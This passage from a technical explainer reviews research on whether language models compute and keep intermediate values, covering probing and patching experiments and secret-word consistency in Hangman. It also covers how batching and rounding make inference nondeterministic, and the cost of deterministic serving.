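where the training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. If the probe does well on new problems, the hidden state contains information about the value. But a probe only observes the model, so it can't show whether the model uses that information.

Patching tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on two problems, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the other theatre has 18 rows, so it has 432 seats and a Saturday audience of 374. If a patch at one token changes the model's answer from 350 to 374, the answer depends on something at that token, which could be the seat count of 432 or just the row count of 18.

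### Sub-answers before and during the chain

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used both methods on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model's chain of thought repeats the equation for B, gives B = 5, and then works out A = 1 + 5 = 6. They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer on 10,000 problems, and tested each probe on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training problems. They counted a value as present once a probe reached 90% accuracy.

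Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe identified the value of B correctly 50.5% of the time and the value of A 17.9% of the time. During the chain, both figures rose to 97% or more. Across nine models, the best probe accuracy for B before the chain ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%, and it passed 90% for every model only after the model had started writing. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute sub-answers while they write the chain. When B needed no calculation, as in "B = 2", the probe was correct every time before the chain.

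The patching results agree. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write "B = 5", patching the equation in the chain changed the result, but patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. When the model then wrote the 5 again in "A = 1 + 5", that 5 depended strongly on the line "B = 5" and hardly at all on "B = 2 + 3", so Kudo and colleagues infer that the model reused the written result instead of recomputing it.

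The 90% threshold is questionable, however. An accuracy of 50.5% is far above chance, so the hidden states before the chain of thought contained something related to B. The threshold is also too strict for the test without a chain of thought, where the model answered only 77.8% of the problems correctly. On the rest, it may have held a wrong value internally, and a probe trained to find the right value would then be unlikely to reach 90%.

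### Why a readable value may be a trace of the inputs

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) offers another explanation for results like the 50.5%. Hidden states late in a prompt retain traces of the numbers in the question, and a probe can use these to predict a sum the model never computed. In Kudo and colleagues' problems every value is a single digit, so if B is 8 plus something, B must be 8 or 9. A probe that detected only the 8 and the plus sign could be right about half the time.

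A failed probe is also weak evidence that a value is absent, because a probe can miss a value that is present. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed in one digit, then looked for that digit in the hidden state at the last token. Ordinary probes, which use one prompt at a time, identified it 12–27% of the time, and at most 52% of the time after training on 45,000 questions. Subtracting the average hidden state of the ten copies removed what they had in common, and a probe could then identify the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models and at least 92% of the time in a fourth. In the fourth model, such a probe could even identify a colour word from an irrelevant sentence at least 99% of the time.

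Shalev Merin therefore puts a candidate value such as *a* + *b* through three main tests.

- **Copying:** The probe must predict the value better than the same kind of probe could from the separate digits alone.
- **Operation:** The problems come in pairs that differ only in whether the model has to add or subtract. If the hidden state merely mixes the two numbers, it will contain traces of both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, whichever the problem needs.
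- **Use:** Shalev Merin patches only the part of the hidden state that varies with the candidate value, after removing whatever also varies with the copied digits. The answer must change more often than it does after a patch to a random part of the same size.

The operation test measures how much of the variation in the hidden states each candidate explains. $D_+$ is the share that *a* + *b* explains minus the share that *a* − *b* explains, in the addition problems. $D_-$ is the reverse difference in the subtraction problems. The score is

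$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

If the model represents sums more strongly than differences, $D_+$ rises and $D_-$ falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. A value passes if $D_+$ and $D_-$ are both positive and *I* is at least 30% of the share that the needed value explains. In 420 simulations of pure mixing, the ratio of *I* to that share never exceeded 19%.

An earlier version of this test compared probe accuracy, and it failed on a value that was certainly present. One token before the model wrote the sum of two digits, probes could predict arbitrary functions of those digits 99–100% of the time, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the sum from the other functions. This is a good reason to try such tests on known cases first.

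### A country that the model uses but doesn't write

One of these known cases was two-hop recall, in which the model has to find one fact to look up another. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", and Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital without writing the country. For example, if the city is Lyon, the model has to recall that Lyon is in France and that the capital of France is Paris.

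Patching only the part of the hidden state that encodes the country, at the city's last token, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Patching the whole hidden state did so in 85%, and patching a random part never did. The model had therefore formed and used an intermediate result without writing it.

At the prompt's last token, a simple classifier could identify the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But patching the whole hidden state there had no effect in the layers Shalev Merin tested. So the country was still present at that token, but the answer didn't depend on it there.

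### What the re-test left unresolved

Shalev Merin then repeated Kudo and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Before the chain, the probe was right about B 64% of the time. The value passed the copying test, but the operation test was inconclusive at every position.

The patches suggest that the model mostly relied on copies of the inputs. In a shorter format, where the chain doesn't repeat B's equation, patching the end of that equation in the question changed the written B in 96% of pairs. Patching only the part that encodes the copied digit also changed it in 96%, while patching the part specific to B changed it in 2%.

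Shalev Merin tested whether the later tokens carry B when the model answers without a chain. For example, 1 + (3 + 2) and 2 + (3 + 1) both equal 6. If a patch carries B = 4 from the second problem into the first, the model should answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is wrong for both problems. Shalev Merin patched all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, in every layer. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% after a patch at the digit that differed. The model evidently went back to the digits in the question instead of carrying their sum forward.

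The two problems in each of these pairs have the same final answer, so the pairs can't show whether the model carries a finished answer. In pairs with different answers, the same patch produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, below the 10% that Shalev Merin required. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The patch may have carried a weak form of the answer, or B together with the other number, or copies of the inputs.

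Another difficulty is that, in the theatre problem, a hidden state that contains the answer 350 and a copy of the 58 empty seats also contains enough information to recover 408, since 408 = 350 + 58. Shalev Merin found this problem in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times. In word problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, the hidden state just before the answer's last digit contained a faint trace of *a* + *b*, which passed the operation test. But adding *c* back to the answer could produce the same trace.

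Without a chain, the results support Kudo and colleagues' conclusion only for the sub-answer by itself, in one model and with single-digit sums. With a chain, the tests couldn't determine whether B existed before the model started writing. The country example shows that models can use an unwritten result within a prompt, but in a multi-step calculation they may skip that result and go back to its inputs.

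### A secret word in Hangman

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word, and the player guesses letters. A reasoning model can pick the word in its hidden chain of thought, but many chat systems discard that text before the next turn, so the word can disappear just as the 408 could. In *Allow configuration for passing previous thinking tokens*, a request on a software project's discussion page, ihower writes that Claude models starting with Opus 4.5 and Gemini models starting with Gemini 3 can keep the hidden text if the developer sends it back.

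*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which Gemini 3's secret word did not stay the same. The summary of the model's reasoning first showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When the player asked about the letter A, the model answered that there was none, and the summary now gave the word as "JUNGLE".

A single game rarely exposes such a switch, so they copied the dialogue after four turns and continued it in several separate branches. In one branch, the player asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, the player asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them were meant to fit the letters so far. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. The failures fell into four types:

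- The model gave the word away during the game.
- It confirmed the revealed word and at least one other.
- It denied the revealed word and confirmed another.
- It denied every candidate.

Baldelli and colleagues also ran a version in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. They tested two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of agent. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

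| Agent | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| With one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| With all its hidden reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| With a private note, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did badly because they mostly stored what was in the visible conversation, such as the player's wish to guess the letter H. The private note contained the word itself and usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full hidden reasoning needed.

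Having somewhere to write is not enough if the model doesn't use it. Qwen3-32B passed 12% of the Hangman runs when it decided for itself when to update the note, and 92% when the software updated the note after every turn. The same model did badly on the illness task even with its reasoning kept. Baldelli and colleagues found a strong tendency to give the secret away in that task, which better memory wouldn't fix.

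Writing down the chosen object doesn't prevent every contradiction either. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of trials. This rose to only 21% when the researchers named the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also supplied the correct order of the objects by weight, size and so on. They attribute the contradictions mainly to the missing internal state, but most trials still failed when the model was given both the object and the correct orderings.

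### An agent whose secret is always "apple"

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent limited to the visible conversation can't be both consistent and secretive. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the visible history before turn *t* and $x_t$ the player's new message. The agent's reply $y_t$ comes from a distribution that depends only on these two:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1},\, x_t)$$

The rules of the game determine the correct reply $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ for each secret *s*. An agent is consistent if all its replies are correct for some fixed secret. It satisfies secrecy if at least one other word fits the visible history until the rules single out the secret.

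The proof uses two words that both fit the history, such as "table" and "cable", and a guessed letter that appears in only one of them, such as T. The agent, as host, must say yes if the secret is "table" and no if it is "cable". Its input is the same either way, so its replies have the same distribution and can't be right in both cases.

But an agent whose secret is always "apple" seems to meet both definitions as worded, which the theorem rules out. The agent needs only the visible text, because it can check every guess against the same word. It is consistent because all its replies are correct for one fixed secret. It also satisfies secrecy, because if the player guesses E, the agent shows an E in fifth place, which also fits "house" and "table".

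The proof fails because it requires the agent to answer correctly whether the secret is "table" or "cable", whereas the definition of consistency requires correct answers for only one fixed secret. The "apple" agent never has to play with any other word. The definitions don't require the choice of secret to vary, which answers the possible objection that this agent doesn't really choose one.

The theorem therefore also needs the condition that the same visible history can occur with at least two different secrets, and that the agent must answer correctly for whichever one it has. With this condition the proof works and is almost immediate, because a reply that depends only on the text can't also depend on a secret that the text doesn't determine.

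Real models are fairly similar to the "apple" agent. Qwen3-235B chose "apple" more often than any other word, and GPT-OSS-120B had a strong bias toward "planet". Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always produce the same secret.

### A host that picks a new word every turn

An agent without memory can even imitate a host with varied secrets, as long as nobody copies the dialogue. Suppose it picks a new word at every turn, with the probabilities that a real host's word would have given the conversation so far, and answers accordingly. The probability of a reply *y* is then

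$$P(y \mid H_{t-1}, x_t) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid H_{t-1})\,\mathbf{1}\big[R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t) = y\big]$$

This is the same as for a host that chose one word at the start. Each possible conversation is therefore as likely with one host as with the other, so no player can tell them apart from a single game.

Asking about each word in a separate branch distinguishes the improvising host from one with a fixed word. If "table" and "cable" are the only words left and equally likely, the improvising host confirms each half the time, so it confirms both in a quarter of cases and denies both in another quarter. A host with a fixed word always confirms exactly one. The low scores of the plain agents therefore show that they neither stored a word nor reliably arrived at the same one in each branch. A high score wouldn't prove storage, because the "apple" agent would also pass.

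Another test by Huang and colleagues has the same limitation. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model has a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. Most of the 17 models nearly always said no, so their sums were close to 0 and they can't have been answering honestly about a stored number.

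However, the improvising host would score exactly 1, and so would a model that always picks 7. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, with 0.605 coming from the number 7. At a temperature of 0.1, it scored 0.985, with 0.895 coming from 7. Huang and colleagues' test can therefore detect when a model has not stored a number, but a score near 1 is not evidence that it has.

### When recomputation can replace memory

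The "apple" agent doesn't need to remember its word because it can always produce the same one again. More generally, an agent can recompute a secret from the opening message $x_1$ with a fixed function *f*, and reply with

$$y_t = R\big(f(x_1),\, H_{t-1},\, x_t\big)$$

This works only if the computation is deterministic and unaffected by the intervening text, so that the player's guesses can't change the word. The secret can still vary between games if the opening message contains something that varies, such as the time. A player who knows *f* could work out the secret, though, unless *f* also takes a private key as input. The agent would have to store the key, but could use the same one in every game.

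Sometimes recomputation works even without a fixed starting point. In a third experiment, Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers, rearrange them in several steps, set one aside, remove others until one was left, and then name both the last number and the one set aside. These two are always equal, whatever the four starting numbers are. Most models scored below 6% when they answered directly, but DeepSeek-R1 was right in all 150 trials. It could pick four numbers at the end and carry out the whole procedure in its chain of thought, because both answers went into the same reply.

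Language models generally don't meet the two conditions when they pick a word. Sampling can produce a different word each time, and Gemini 3 had the guess "A" in its context when it switched to "JUNGLE". A strong preference for certain words didn't ensure consistency either, since the plain agents passed at most 12% of the Hangman runs even at a temperature of 0.3.

The product 17 × 24 is easier to recover than a secret word, because the question determines it and any correct method gives the same number. But some intermediate results are choices. If the theatre had 17 rows of 23 seats, half of its 391 seats would be 195.5, and the model would have to round up or down. The question doesn't specify which, so a model that rounds up for Sunday's takings could later round down for Sunday's audience without making an arithmetic mistake. To keep the two consistent, it should write down the rounded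 number for later steps to use, or follow a fixed rounding rule.

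## Whether deterministic inference would make repeated sub-steps agree

Removing the randomness from sampling would not guarantee that repeated sub-steps agree. Engineers can now make a model return exactly the same text every time it receives the same prompt, but the context changes as the model writes. When it calculates 17 × 24 in Saturday's line, its context differs from the one it had for the same calculation in Friday's line.

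Even with greedy decoding, the same prompt can produce different text because of rounding and the way servers group different users' requests.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1234, which rounds to 1230. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1230 and the second gives 8. Their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240.

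Real machines work in binary but have the same problem. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

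### Why the order changes

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects a common explanation as the main cause of nondeterminism. The explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Software can add numbers that way, but according to the paper, the calculations that generate text almost never do. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results down to the last bit.

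The order changes because of other users' requests. A server groups requests into a batch and processes them together, and the software divides up the additions according to the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip that has two cores and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the software keeps both cores busy by splitting the sum:

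$$(a + b) + (c + d)$$

If there are four requests, each core handles whole requests and adds *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right. With the numbers above, the user would get 1240 from a quiet server and 1230 from a busy one.

The server is deterministic in the sense that the same batch always gives the same results. But users can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so the output looks random to them. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

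The effect doesn't always grow with batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt that Qwen3-8B answered with greedy decoding in batches of different sizes. The text departed from the original at token 58 in a batch of 8, but matched it completely in batches of 32 and 128. A single prompt shows that such changes can happen, but not how often.

### From a rounding error to a different text

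Rounding errors rarely matter when one token is far ahead of the others. If only two tokens are in contention and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount δ, the probability *p* of the first one changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

For δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four kinds of chip, with 50 runs of each set-up. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied between runs, while those from about 0.2 to 0.8 varied much more, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change the answer when a model gives 408 a probability near 1, and is more likely to change a word where several would do.

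Greedy decoding can turn such a small shift into a different token. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead, and the two runs had different contexts from then on.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared responses from a busy server with responses to the same requests processed one at a time. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. They compared the texts position by position, so one extra word would misalign everything after it, and the texts may have been more alike than this suggests.

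Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

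Different text often leads to the same answer in mathematics too. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran 1,319 grade-school word problems with greedy decoding at three levels of server load:

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Each model's overall accuracy varied by about 0.3 percentage points, because about as many answers became wrong as became right. If the noise in Chen and colleagues' greedy outputs was similar, it explains little of the inconsistency they reported, though their models and tasks differed.

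### Larger effects in long chains of thought

Rounding matters more when a model writes a long chain of thought on a hard problem. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the set-up changed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

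| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of response length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it stores numbers more precisely than BF16 and covers a smaller range. Yuan and colleagues summarize the BF16 figures as variation of "up to 9%" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups must have been larger.

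The small test set accounts for part of this, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On 500 easier problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. If answers had changed independently and equally often on both sets, the standard deviation would have fallen from 9.15 points on the smaller set to about 2.2 on the larger one. The hard problems were therefore probably more sensitive to rounding. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought, varied by 1.71 points and 211 tokens on AIME.

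Higher precision makes differences rarer, even though the order of addition can still vary. On the 500 easier problems, over 90% of the DeepSeek model's responses differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in BF16 and converting each part to FP32 just before using it. This method used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses differed.

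Choosing a particular batch size is not a reliable way to reduce variation in token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. The experiments aren't directly comparable because Yuan's team used several GPUs at once and Fu's team used one.

### Making the order independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch invariance, which means adding up each request's numbers in the same order no matter what else is in the batch. Three kinds of calculation in a language model involve long sums, and each needs its own fix.

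Normalization rescales the list of numbers for each token, which requires adding up their squares. One core normally computes the whole sum for a token, but with a small batch the software may split the sum to keep more cores busy. The batch-invariant version either never splits the sum or always splits it the same way.

Matrix multiplication adds up many products to get each output. Ordinary software may split these sums when the batch is small, or switch to chip instructions that add in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for every batch size, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with the standard library.

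Attention is the hardest operation to make deterministic because it combines information from all the earlier tokens. To avoid repeating work, the software stores some values for each token it has already processed. Suppose it has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, and sums over them in blocks of up to 32. If it handles the two groups separately, it uses blocks of 32, 32 and 16 for the stored tokens, then 32 and 16 for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it uses four blocks of 32. This different grouping can change the rounding even though the tokens are the same.

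The fix is to add the new values to the store before dividing the whole list. If several cores share a long list, the software must also use a set part size instead of a set number of parts. For example, it would divide 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, rather than four parts of 250.

This affects experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought and let the model continue. The model wrote the original chain one token at a time, but when researchers put the same text into a prompt, the software processes many tokens together. With ordinary software, the continuation could therefore change even if the researchers edited nothing. Restarting from an unedited copy of the chain provides a control.

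With all three fixes, the 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The fixes also slowed generation. Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after improvements to attention.

### Later systems and their costs

Later systems have greatly reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. SGLang is a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, SGLang's deterministic mode took about 34% longer on average than its ordinary mode with the two fastest versions of attention. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one.

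LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, lets the model generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards. A second pass processes the recent tokens again in batches of a fixed size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If the two passes produce different tokens, the system keeps the text before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass, and continues from there. It also replaces the stored attention values with those from the second pass, because small differences in them could affect later tokens.

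LLM-42 adds overhead only to requests that need determinism. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them and cut total output by 56%, while LLM-42 cut it by about 2%. LLM-42 is less attractive when every request needs determinism. In Xin and colleagues' tests of that case on a busy server, it took four to five times as long as their own system, Detent.

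Detent keeps the fast software but fixes in advance how to divide the additions, regardless of the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size. One generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 19.4 for the standard software and 88.4 for batch-invariant software.

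Model developers have also adopted the technique. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant calculations from training through to use, with little loss of speed. However, new optimisations can break batch invariance. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published pieces of GPU code from projects that use AI agents to write it, and found that 19 were not batch-invariant.

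Speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against deterministic inference. A more serious limitation is that the guarantees cover only one set-up. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the chip, the software version, the number format or the number of GPUs sharing the model, and users of a commercial service usually can't control any of these.

A service may not use greedy decoding even when a user asks for it. DeepSeek's documentation states that its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this by sending DeepSeek-R1 the same problem twice with the temperature set to zero. Both runs gave the same correct answer, but the derivations differed.

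### The same sub-step in two different contexts

Deterministic inference makes the output a fixed function *G* of the context *C* and, if the model samples, a seed *s*, which is a number that determines all the random draws. Let $C_F$ be the context when the model begins the multiplication in Friday's line, and $C_S$ the context when it begins Saturday's. Determinism guarantees that $G(C_F, s)$ is the same in every run, and so is $G(C_S, s)$. It doesn't guarantee that

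$$G(C_F, s) = G(C_S, s)$$

because $C_S$ contains everything the model has written in between.

| Comparison | Result with deterministic inference |
|---|---|
| The whole prompt, sent twice with the same seed | Identical |
| Friday's 17 × 24 in two such runs | Identical |
| Friday's and Saturday's 17 × 24 in one run | May differ |
| 17 × 24 asked alone and inside the theatre problem | May differ |

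Even with deterministic inference, two occurrences of the same sub-step may add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Gond and colleagues point out that determinism only requires a given position in the text to use the same order in every run, so different positions can use different orders. But the difference in context between the two occurrences probably matters far more than any difference in rounding.

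Greedy decoding can make two occurrences of a sub-step agree more often or less often. Suppose the model computes the product each time without using its earlier answer. In Friday's line, it assigns a probability of 80% to 408 and 20% to 398. The table shows the results for two possible sets of probabilities in Saturday's line.

| Saturday's probabilities | Agreement with sampling | Agreement with greedy decoding |
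|---|---|---|
| 408: 55%, 398: 45% | 53% | 100% |
| 408: 45%, 398: 55% | 47% | 0% |

A small change in the context can therefore turn perfect agreement into a contradiction that appears in every run. Batch invariance would make either result repeatable, but it wouldn't make the answers in the second row agree.

None of these studies measured how often repeated sub-steps within one chain agree under deterministic inference, but there is good evidence that context affects greedy answers. Serval's counter made no errors in 8,000 steps with greedy decoding, yet it failed in every run after Serval inserted irrelevant text. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a different kind of task, in which GPT-OSS-20B chose pronouns. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the cases where context affected the choice but didn't eliminate them.

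### What a fixed seed repeats

Determinism doesn't require greedy decoding. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request, so that sampled text also repeats exactly. It uses a standard method in which the software adds a random number $g_i$ to each token's score $u_i$ and takes the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(u_i + \tau g_i)$$

With random numbers of the right kind, this is equivalent to sampling at temperature τ. The seed determines every $g_i$, but Saturday's tokens get different random numbers from Friday's, so a fixed seed doesn't make the two lines agree.

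In the earlier example where the model multiplies 17 by 24 separately for each day, all three results match in about 52% of runs. If a tester fixes the seed, the model repeats the same run every time, but for about 48% of seeds that run contains results that don't all match.

In tests of repeated sub-steps, deterministic inference is best used with many different seeds, because it lets the tester reproduce any contradiction and investigate it. Running 100 different seeds provides 100 separate samples, whereas running one seed 100 times produces a self-agreement rate of 100% but reveals no more about the distribution than a single run.

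Using the same seed helps less when the set-ups differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared the tokens one set-up generated with those another would have chosen given the same preceding text and seed. More than 98% matched. But if exactly 98% matched and mismatches were independent, two separately generated 200-token texts would be identical less than 2% of the time.

### The case for reproducibility

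Reproducible output still helps research. If a tester changes Friday's 408 to 398 and Saturday's line then differs, deterministic inference rules out server load as the cause. The tester still needs to make harmless edits for comparison and run the test with several seeds.

Reproducibility also helps customers check what they are paying for. Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider was running a compressed version of a model. Their method needs a shared seed or greedy decoding, but not exact reproducibility, because it tolerates small rounding differences.

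The strongest practical case for deterministic inference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and differences in rounding can make the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Training then uses slightly wrong probabilities.

In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, the average reward with standard software fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When both parts performed exactly the same calculations, the reward reached 0.843. They chose a training recipe already known to collapse, so the test doesn't show how often collapse happens. Thinking Machines Lab also saw training collapse, but a statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it too, so exact agreement isn't the only remedy.

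### The case against forced determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making deterministic output standard would hide variation that evaluators need to see. The paper distinguishes three goals: identical output, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning. It argues that the last two should usually take priority because a single output reveals little about the distribution.

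The argument is especially strong for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of sampled runs, greedy decoding will probably never produce one. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

Joshi and colleagues' experiments give less support for their case against deterministic software. On four language tasks, they compared one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten sampled answers. When they reworded the questions, Claude kept 79–82% of its original accuracy with greedy decoding and 85–91% with voting. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of having ten answers.

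In another test, models wrote summaries that had to follow detailed instructions. Llama 3 fully succeeded 48% of the time with greedy decoding and 64% when the researchers kept the best of eight samples. But they chose the best sample using the same scores that defined success, so extra attempts were bound to help. Neither test compared batch-invariant software with ordinary software.

Batch invariance doesn't remove sampling. An evaluator can run SGLang in deterministic mode at a temperature of 0.7, use a different seed for each of 100 runs, and see the same range of answers as without that mode. Joshi and colleagues' objection therefore applies to evaluations that use only one greedy answer or one seed. They accept deterministic inference for debugging, checking whether a software update has changed anything, and reinforcement learning that needs exact probabilities.
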